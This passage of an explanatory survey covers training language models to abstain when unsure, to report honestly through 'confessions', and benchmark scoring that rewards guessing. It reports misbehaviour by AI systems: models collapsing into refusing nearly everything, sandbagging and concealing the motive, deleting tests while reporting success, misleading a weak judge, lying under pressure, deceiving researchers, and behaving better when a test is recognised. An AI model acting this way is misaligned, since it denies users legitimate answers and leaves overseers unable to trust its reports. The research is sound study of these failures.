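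A well-calibrated model may still be unable to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the 100-question example, a model that always stated 57.5% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but that figure would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. The trained model scored 0.69 on a measure of how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on the questions it was trained for.

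### How a model learns to stop trying

In 2026, several teams found that three-way rewards can lead a model to abstain on nearly everything. This is partly due to how GRPO calculates its scores. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard question, seven wrong and one "I don't know". With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the average score is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The abstention therefore gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. A single right answer among seven wrong ones would get the same +2.6.

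Abstaining may be the right response to that question, but the update changes parameters that the model uses for every question. The model can therefore learn to abstain in general, and it can do so much faster than it learns new answers because "I don't know" is the same reply each time.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the abstention trap. They found that early in training, the most common groups affecting abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. A Llama model trained with the three-way reward and small batches soon abstained on every question. All its scores were then equal, so it could no longer learn.

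*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the KL penalty, which pulls a model back towards its starting version, does not prevent the model from ceasing to answer. Let a be the probability that the model attempts an answer. The reward and the KL penalty both adjust the internal score that determines a, each in proportion to a × (1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001. As a approaches zero, the effects of the reward for right answers and of the KL penalty therefore fade together.

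Their proof covers simplified models and assumes that answering everything loses points on average. In the 100-question example, a penalty of 1 is safe because answering everything still earns 15 points, but a penalty of 3 is dangerous because answering everything loses 70. This is true even though the best policy, answering only the questions the model reliably gets right, would still earn 40. While the model is collapsing, its average reward rises from −70 towards 0, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

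Che and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard questions chosen to meet this condition. In all three runs, the model's median probability of attempting 500 questions it could answer fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. This is strong evidence that penalties on hard questions can suppress answers to easy ones. Unlike GRPO, the training algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, so that division cannot be the only cause of the suppression.

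A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers suggest that TruthRL escaped this collapse because it used a penalty of 1 and probably trained on questions that the model could answer often enough.

The proposed remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The reward uses a Brier score for the reported confidence and gives extra weight to correctness. When the model is in use, the developer withholds low-confidence answers. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. The confidence figures came from a separate linear readout of the model's internal state, so the experiment does not show that the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

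### Rewards that follow what the model knows

Other fixes still let the model abstain but vary the reward for abstaining by question. KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, checks whether any answer in the group is correct. If at least one is, KARL treats the question as within the model's knowledge and gives −1 to both abstentions and errors. If none is, it gives abstentions 1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so the model learns nothing from a group of answers containing only errors and abstentions. The other half use the new reward, which keeps the model abstaining some of the time. The second stage uses the new reward for all questions. When Gao and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards in the first stage, the model completely stopped abstaining and never started again.

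The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, as shares of all questions.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama, three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
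| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL prevented the loss of right answers but produced more wrong ones than the three-way reward. With a penalty of 1 per error, KARL scored slightly better on Llama (26.0 vs. 23.4) and worse on Qwen (2.1 vs. 6.8). With a penalty of 3, it scored worse on both.

KARL's rule explains some of this. If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, a group of eight attempts will usually include at least one right answer, so KARL usually punishes abstaining on it. When the other seven attempts are all answers, answering and abstaining earn about the same average reward at 20% confidence. That break-even point is 50% for the three-way reward, and groups of sixteen lower KARL's to about 13%. KARL therefore sets a lower threshold for answering as well as avoiding collapse. *REIN* (2026), which uses a similar test of what a model knows, also notes that the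 result depends on the group size and sampling settings.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advantage rather than the reward. After GRPO calculates the advantages, it adds 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. This discourages abstaining on easy questions and encourages it on hard ones. Adding the same amount to the reward instead shifted the group's average, weakened the signal for rare right answers and lowered accuracy.

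But in the group with seven wrong answers, s is 0, so TIAR raises the abstention's advantage from 2.6 to 3.6. TIAR can therefore counter needless abstention on easy questions, but it strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should often decline to answer, TIAR beat the three-way reward on 17 of 31 data sets. That is close to half, and each result comes from a single training run, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

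Search agents, which look up several documents before they answer, are especially prone to abstaining because it is much easier than searching. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave an agent 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. In theory, an agent should then abstain only when its confidence is below 5%, but one that had seen no example searches before this training abstained on 99.9% of the questions and got none right.

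Their solution is to measure in advance how often the agent answers each training question correctly, then give larger rewards for abstaining on the harder ones. At their preferred setting, the reward for abstaining is 0.01 on a question the agent gets right 95% of the time and 0.28 on one it gets right 20% of the time. The method also lowers these rewards whenever the agent abstains more often than expected.

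The table compares agents that had first learned from 5,000 example searches.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Adjusted to each question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The adjusted reward kept about four more right answers per 100 questions than the fixed one and avoided almost as many errors. This is clearer evidence for adapting the reward than the KARL or TIAR results, because right answers increased with almost no increase in wrong ones. The researchers warn that an agent trained this way may refuse more often on subjects it knows less about, such as minority cultures.

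### Letting the user set the threshold

All these methods set the balance between answers and errors during training. Explicit confidence targets instead let a user state in the prompt how reliable an answer must be, and the model answers or abstains accordingly. To train for a target t, a developer can set the penalty for a wrong answer to t / (1 − t), which is the threshold formula solved for the penalty. A target of 75% gives a penalty of 3.

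An earlier attempt to train a model this way failed because the model abstained equally often whatever the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a group contains only two different scores, the division cancels the size of the gap between them. In a group of seven errors and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of 2.6 whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. Most groups had only one or two different scores, so the model received almost no information about the target.

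He and colleagues subtract the group's average but do not divide by the standard deviation, so the abstention's advantage is 0.875 at a penalty of 1 and 7.875 at a penalty of 9. Very high targets could then dominate training, because a target of 99% implies a penalty of 99. The researchers therefore gradually scale down the rewards for high targets during training. Every score for a given target shrinks by the same factor, so the threshold stays the same.

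As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the three-way reward or the earlier method barely changed. This is good evidence that one model can learn to adjust to different targets, but its accuracy still fell well short of the 90% target.

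The results were much weaker for obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of hard factual questions, a 30-billion-parameter model got only 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. When it could choose which questions to answer, its accuracy on those fell short of the target by an average of 36.8 percentage points, compared with 37.2 points for a model given ordinary right-or-wrong training. It abstained more often than that model but was hardly better at choosing which questions to answer. The 30-billion-parameter model met every target on school mathematics problems.

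### Choosing the penalty

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the error would do. A quiz player may want a guess at 30% confidence, but a nurse checking a dose would want far more certainty. General-purpose assistants serve both, so stated confidence targets and reported confidence suit them better than one fixed penalty.

Even for a single use, models may not respond to the penalty as the formula predicts. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested several penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using school mathematics problems. Below a critical penalty, the model still answered most of the problems it should have abstained on. At a penalty 25% above that level, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had often got wrong before training and on 1% of the rest, which is the right pattern but a weak effect.

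At four times the critical penalty, answering required 90% confidence. The model then abstained even on problems it had always solved, and when it did answer, it was right only 77–80% of the time. A developer therefore can't calculate a penalty from the formula and assume the model will follow it. To be safe, developers have to measure right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately at each setting.

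### Questions without an answer key

These rewards depend on knowing which answers are right, and marking mistakes change how confident the model must be for answering to be worthwhile. If a marker rejects 10% of right answers, perhaps because the model wrote "Holland" where the key has "the Netherlands", a penalty of 3 requires 83% confidence instead of 75%. At a penalty of 9, answering has no higher expected reward than admitting ignorance, even when the model is certain. Errors on this scale are realistic, since Pan and colleagues marked answers with a small Llama model that agreed with human judgements 82.3% of the time in an earlier check.

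Long answers are harder still, because they can contain many claims with different levels of confidence and, as with the binary reward, one error makes the whole answer count as wrong. A three-way reward with a penalty of 1 would favour refusing whenever the answer is more likely than not to contain an error, although leaving out the doubtful claims would serve the reader better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with only three outcomes is poorly suited to long or open-ended text. Methods that check each claim are more promising for such text, but they need sources to check against.

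Abstention can also spread to tasks where it is unhelpful. After training on short factual questions, the Llama model with the three-way reward abstained on 28.1% of a set of reasoning problems, and its correct answers there fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, they fell only to 62.5%. But on school mathematics, Wei et al. and Gao et al. both found fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones, so learning to abstain on factual questions doesn't always damage other skills.

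In conversation, the best response to uncertainty is often a partial answer or a question to the user. A model asked for the dose of a medicine may need the patient's age, and asking for it would be more useful than an honest "I don't know." Pan and colleagues note that their method and tests, which use single questions, do not capture this.

Questions with false premises remain difficult too. On one such set in AbstentionBench, the Llama models trained with TIAR and with the three-way reward each abstained on only 46.7% of the questions they should have declined. A model that fails to detect the false premise may be confident in its answer, in which case a reward for abstaining when unsure would not teach it to decline.

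## Training honesty as a separate goal

A model that misses a false premise may give a confident wrong answer without being dishonest, because the answer matches what it has learned. A model can also be dishonest by giving an answer that conflicts with what it has learned. In one experiment in *Honesty Is a Race*, a small model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules, and it received some reward for "yes" even without a proof. The model learned to say "yes" when the conclusion did not follow. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, could still be used to distinguish the conclusions that followed from those that did not.

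A correctness score treats these two failures the same way, although the first requires better information and the second requires a reward that favours reporting it. Several teams have therefore trained models for honesty using separate data or a reward separate from the preference score.

### What counts as honest

*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of AI speech, calls a system truthful if what it states is true, undeluded if what it believes is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Honesty therefore guarantees truthfulness only in a system with no false beliefs. A system that believes and states nothing meets all three definitions, so training must also reward answering.

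Researchers define a model's "belief" in different ways. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the model's picture of the world. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a belief as the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions. They then give the model a reason to say something else, and count its statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

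Three invented cases test these definitions. One model always gives the same wrong year for a treaty. Another assigns 1847 a 20% probability, more than any other year, but answers "1847" without expressing any doubt and happens to be right. A coding assistant deletes three failing tests and reports that all the remaining tests pass.

| Case | Is the statement true? | Is it honest under Friedl and colleagues' definition? | Is it a lie under Ren and colleagues' test? |
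|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | No | Yes | No |
| Lucky guess stated as knowledge | Yes | Yes | No, if the model's answers vary when asked again |
| True but misleading report | Yes | Yes | No, because the test covers only explicit falsehoods |

Neither definition counts any of the three as dishonest. *Truthful AI* also describes a broader standard, under which a system is open about the limits of its knowledge and does not mislead with true statements. This standard would rule out both the flat guess and the report on the tests, but *Truthful AI* calls it too vague to enforce. A developer who trains for the narrower kind of honesty therefore also has to reward accurate confidence and complete reporting, or both habits can persist.

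Ren and colleagues tested 30 leading models of early 2025 on 1,500 examples, and none was clearly honest in more than 46% of them. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation of 0.87) but to lie more under pressure (correlation of −0.60 with honesty). Newer models may behave differently, but this is good evidence that greater knowledge does not by itself make a model honest.

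### Teaching a model to refuse

The first honesty training, in 2023, addressed questions that models could not answer correctly. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that fine-tuning a model on answers it does not know teaches it to guess, the problem that FLAME later tried to avoid. They had the model answer each training question once and checked its answers against the answer key. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong.

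Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled ten answers from the model to each question. In their simplest version, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten was right, and the training data paired all the remaining questions with refusals. A second version also stated the model's confidence in words before the answer to each known question. A third put all ten samples into the training data and replaced the wrong ones with refusals.

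The table shows results for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on trivia questions. The first column of figures covers questions that neither the original nor the tuned model answered correctly, and the second covers questions that the original model got right.

| Method | Declined when it could not answer | Declined when it could | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
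| Prompt that permits refusal | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Refusals for unknown questions | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Refusals and confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All ten samples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The habit carried over to 1,000 questions about scientific literature too recent for the model to know. The version that expressed its confidence in words declined to answer 80% of them, compared with 34% for the simplest version. Yang and colleagues also found support for the diagnosis in *R-Tuning*. When they fine-tuned the model on correct answers alone, about a quarter of which it was unlikely to have known, its accuracy on a set of familiar questions fell from 100% to 88%.

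Sampling gives only a rough estimate of what a model knows. In the simplest version, as in KARL, a question counts as known if even one sampled answer is correct. On four-option multiple-choice questions, guessing would pass this test 94% of the time. A higher threshold reduces this problem but makes the model refuse more questions it can sometimes answer.

*R-Tuning* also tests a variant that needs no answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "unsure". If a model repeats the same popular myth ten times, this variant labels the question "sure", while the answer key would label it "unsure". Consistency is closer than the answer key to a measure of what the model believes. Most refusal tuning uses the answer key, which measures truth, so it partly trains for truth even when researchers call the goal honesty.

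Yang and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They assume that when a model gets an ordinary trivia question wrong, it has more often made up the answer than stated a false belief, and that models rarely answer wrongly when they know the right answer. The second assumption may hold for trivia, but Ren and colleagues' results show that it fails when a prompt gives the model a reason to lie.

### A separate report on the model's own conduct

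A newer method rewards the answer as usual but also trains the model to produce a second output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write "confessions". After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report that lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. Admitting to cheating raises the report's reward and doesn't change the answer's reward.

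The separation matters because penalizing a model for admitting that it cheated can make denial the better policy. Suppose a judge accepts an honest admission of cheating 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, and each accepted report earns 1 point. Admitting earns 0.9 points on average and denying earns 0.5. If the developer also deducts 1 point from the answer's score whenever the model admits cheating, admitting earns −0.1 on average and denying still earns 0.5. Denying earns more whenever the deduction is above 0.4.

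Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty earns more reward even if the judge is easy to fool, as long as the judge verifies honest admissions more often than it accepts false denials. They expect this to be common because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

OpenAI tested the idea by training both the answer and the confession against a weak judge that was bad at counting. One prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which misled the judge, then admitted in its confession that it had missed the target. As training went on, the judge got worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the model came to confess nearly all of them. This is good evidence for the argument about easy verification,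 though the fault in this task was unusually simple to point out.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all responses on average. The share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

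Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not recognize its mistake. This limits what confessions can do about factual errors. A model that has learned the wrong year for a treaty will honestly report that it answered accurately.

Another failure resembles the misleading report about the deleted tests. In a follow-up with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that confessions became more explicit on most tests but apparently worse on one that tempts a model to underperform by warning that it won't be released if it scores above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these cases as borderline, but by the broader standard in *Truthful AI*, leaving out the motive is a failure of honesty.

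They also compared confessions with monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In many tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning, partly because many of those tests measured whether a hint influenced the model, and being influenced by a hint is not a violation the model should confess. A confession answers only the questions in its format, but it still works when a model writes no reasoning.

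### Combining honesty with the preference score

The simplest way to combine the two goals is a weighted sum, in which the developer subtracts a penalty for dishonesty from the preference score. Suppose a dishonest answer scores 2 preference points more than an honest one, and a detector flags half of all dishonest answers and 10% of honest ones. The penalty then has to exceed 5 points for honest answers to score higher on average, and at that level an honest answer loses half a point on average. Training may therefore favour vague answers that the detector never flags.

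*HACKTRACE* (2026) tests such a penalty in programming, based on the model's own report of whether it cheated. With the penalty, about 17% of attempts were honest solutions that also passed a hidden test, compared with 3–6% under ordinary training. In longer runs, the share of cheating was 0.8%. This is evidence against the concern that penalizing self-reports quickly makes them useless. But honest solutions lost 0.6 reward units on average because the self-reports often flagged them too. A detector that learned from the model's behaviour flagged far fewer honest solutions.

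Too large a reward for the honest verdict can also create new errors. In *Honesty Is a Race*, two code models could either call a program correct, which always earned a reward, or report a bug with an input that exposed it. When the expected reward for reporting a bug was twice the reward for calling the program correct, the models judged correct programs about as well as before training. When it was three times as large, they recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

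A constraint sets a limit on dishonesty, so that training seeks, for example, the highest preference score possible with no more than 1% of answers dishonest. The training algorithm can raise the penalty for dishonesty while the measured rate is above the limit and lower it when the rate is below. This avoids choosing a fixed weight for the penalty, but the limit applies only to the dishonest answers that the detector flags. If it misses three quarters of them, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 4%. A limit on the average rate also allows all the dishonest answers to be about one subject.

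Developers can also apply a limit after training by refusing to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

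GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be much better at working without human help, so its case is a recent sign that honesty can get worse as other abilities improve. The test results don't show which part of its training was responsible.

Developers can train honesty and preferences in separate stages, in either order. The later stage can undo the earlier one, especially if raters prefer confident answers, but the order can also help preserve honesty. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a model that first trained with a high reward for honest verdicts stayed at least 67% honest after the reward was lowered. When the same model trained at the lower reward from the start, it fell to between 4% and 15% honest and recovered to at most 47%.

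Confessions use a separate output channel, so developers can reward them separately from the main answers, but the same network writes both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) warns that honesty training could therefore make the main answers worse. Its method trains honest reporting in a small set of added weights, which the developer switches off while the model answers. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing the network, because the confession can draw on internal activity that never appeared in the text. Neither work settles which arrangement produces better reports.

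### Beliefs that nobody can check directly

To reward honesty, developers need to know what a model believes, which they can only infer. Friedl and colleagues prove that this limits what feedback based on behaviour alone can achieve. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes during training. A model that reports its own best judgement and one that predicts the engineer's verdict earn identical rewards. They differ only later, on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to see. If training doesn't tend to favour one model over the other, it may produce either.

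The result is worse if the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, because every model good enough to earn the highest reward will then reproduce them. Raters who tend to accept confident falsehoods make mistakes of this kind.

The first proof shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely, and it assumes that training favours neither kind of model. OpenAI's case for confessions depends on the contrary claim that telling the truth is easier to learn than maintaining a consistent lie. The experiment with the weak judge supports OpenAI's claim for faults that are easy to describe. *Split Personality Training* also gives some evidence that candour generalizes, describing earlier work in which models that learned to admit mistakes on simple factual questions went on to admit hidden objectives.

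Reading beliefs from inside the network would avoid some of these problems, but current detectors are unreliable in the case that matters most, models that have learned to lie through training. In *Did you lie?* (2026), detectors based on internal activity or output probabilities had a balanced accuracy of 0.50–0.65 on these models, where 0.50 is chance, compared with 0.81–0.85 on models prompted to lie.

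### Sounding candid

Honesty training can also teach models verbal habits that earn reward. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) checked trained models for such habits. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must disclose". Many of its answers were truthful, so this opening did not prove dishonesty, but it also did not help identify which answers to trust. The larger Llama models showed only mild habits.

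Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe large gains in honesty. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, honesty was a core training objective for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the model's system card covers truthfulness, calibration and avoiding misleading framing. Anthropic reports that hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy) were markedly lower in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. Excessively discouraging or moralizing replies became slightly more common. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 summarised its coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases in one test, versus 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Comparisons between released models cannot isolate the effect of honesty training, because much else changed between them.

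Models may also behave better because they recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. Mentioning the benchmark barely changed the previous version's rate. Across a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 at first seemed almost never to cheat, but a closer look found that it had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. These are tentative results from a few days' work.

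In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that investigators in Anthropic's own audit linked signs that the model was treating the situation as a test to a choice it made in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card does not report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a low rate of dishonesty in tests is weak evidence of a low rate in ordinary use.

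### What to do with a confession

Even an accurate confession does not correct the answer. OpenAI presents the method as a way to monitor bad behaviour, not prevent it. A developer could request the confession before the user sees the answer, then withhold the answer or have the model generate another. That would help with faults the model detects, such as a citation it invented, but not with errors it misses.

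Developers may also want to use confessions to train models out of the faults they confess. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that this favours models that hide bad behaviour as well as those that behave well. The *HACKTRACE* result suggests that a penalty on self-reports can work for a while, at least where a hidden test can reveal cheating that the model does not report. For open questions without such a test, a fall in confessions could mean that the model has fewer faults or that it admits fewer of them.

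## Changing pretraining and leaderboards first

A model that abstains when unsure gives fewer wrong answers but usually fewer right ones too, and most public tests count only the right ones. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this scoring is why hallucinations persist even though researchers know several ways to reduce them. Pretraining creates the errors and later training removes some of them. Developers then compare models by accuracy, which favours the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks score answers.

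They first made this case in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They have to explain both why the model lacked the date and why it guessed anyway.

### Generating valid text is harder than recognizing it

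The explanation for the missing knowledge rests on a theorem that connects writing text with judging it. Take a finite set of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E contain an error. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge of validity by calling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues test this judge on an imaginary mixture. Half of it is valid text of the kind the model trained on, and half is errors picked at random. They prove that

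error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a text that contains an error. The misclassification rate is the share of the mixture that the judge misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of the training distribution those texts make up.

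The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake:

- **Accepting an error.** Each error has a probability of 1/(2E) of appearing in the mixture. The judge accepts it only if the model would write it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as high.
- **Rejecting a valid text.** The rejected valid texts make up some share of the training distribution. If δ is small, the model spends about the same share of its own probability on texts below the threshold. Little of that can go to valid texts, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/E, so most of it goes to errors.

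The bound can be very tight, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose the texts are the 365 possible dates for one person's birthday, and the model has no information about which is right. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the mixture, so the misclassification rate is 50%. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

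The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. This makes the result stronger, because real training text contains errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further. The result is informative only when errors far outnumber valid texts and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

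### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala) had already linked errors to facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The newer work extends the result to models that answer prompts and can abstain. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof allows the model to memorize every fact it has seen, including those it has seen only once. Its errors are on facts it has never seen, and a method devised by Alan Turing estimates how many of those there are from the number seen only once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about one in five. When asked for a birthday it has never seen, a calibrated model that gives a date can only guess, and it is wrong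 364 times in 365.

The exact bound, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts several corrections from the share of facts seen once:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, a share of 20% and a δ of zero guarantee an error rate of about 18% if N is 100 million, but only about 8% if N is one million. The rule of thumb therefore needs a very large training set. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the share seen once, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

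The facts must also be arbitrary, meaning no other information helps predict them, and the questions must follow the same distribution as the training examples. Birthdays fit the first condition well. The second is less realistic, because users may ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them. They would then see more errors than the formula implies.

Some errors need another explanation. The titles of books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as publishers' sites and reference lists, yet models have often invented titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

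### Why the errors are not inevitable

Neither bound applies to a model that has stopped imitating its training text. Suppose the training text always gives a date for the birthday in the earlier example, but a tuned model always replies "I don't know". The model then puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the training data, so δ is 1, the bound falls below zero and the theorem no longer requires any errors. The preprint gives a more useful example, a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and declines to answer anything else. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala says that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

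Calibration in these theorems means matching the distribution of the training text, which differs from the agreement between confidence and accuracy measured in earlier sections. A model that abstains exactly when it lacks the answer departs from that distribution but can still report its confidence accurately. Whether preference training damages the second kind of calibration is a separate question.

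Recognizing when to abstain may be easier for a model than acquiring more knowledge. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate its confidence. In the experiments with confidence targets, however, training barely improved a model's choice of which obscure questions to answer.

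### Benchmarks that reward guessing

When a benchmark gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best policy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common this scoring is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Their tasks range from answering multiple-choice science questions to repairing real software.

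The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one with made-up facts.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and abstaining matters more in some of them than in others. IFEval, for example, includes a test of whether a model can write 300 words without a comma, which has little to do with factual uncertainty. The survey still covers tests developers cared about, since OpenAI and Google had published results on several of them.

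The choice of benchmark also matters for social bias. One question in BBQ, a test of bias in question answering, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model trained to guess whenever it is unsure has to pick one of them anyway. HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, includes BBQ on its safety leaderboard, but its main leaderboard, for general ability, consisted of five tests that favour guessing.

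### Telling the model the penalty

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and the rule for setting the penalty is the same one developers use for abstention rewards. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, as with explicit confidence targets. They call this an open rubric and want existing benchmarks to adopt it, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

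An open rubric can reveal whether a model's higher accuracy comes from knowledge or from guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on the rest. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead in accuracy came from guessing more often, not from knowing more.

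The main experiment tested whether different scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question twice, independently.
2. The same model then judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. If not, it abstains.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on all 4,326 questions with four leading models of the time. The table shows each result without the method and then with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty. For the last two columns, the prompt included the scoring rule.

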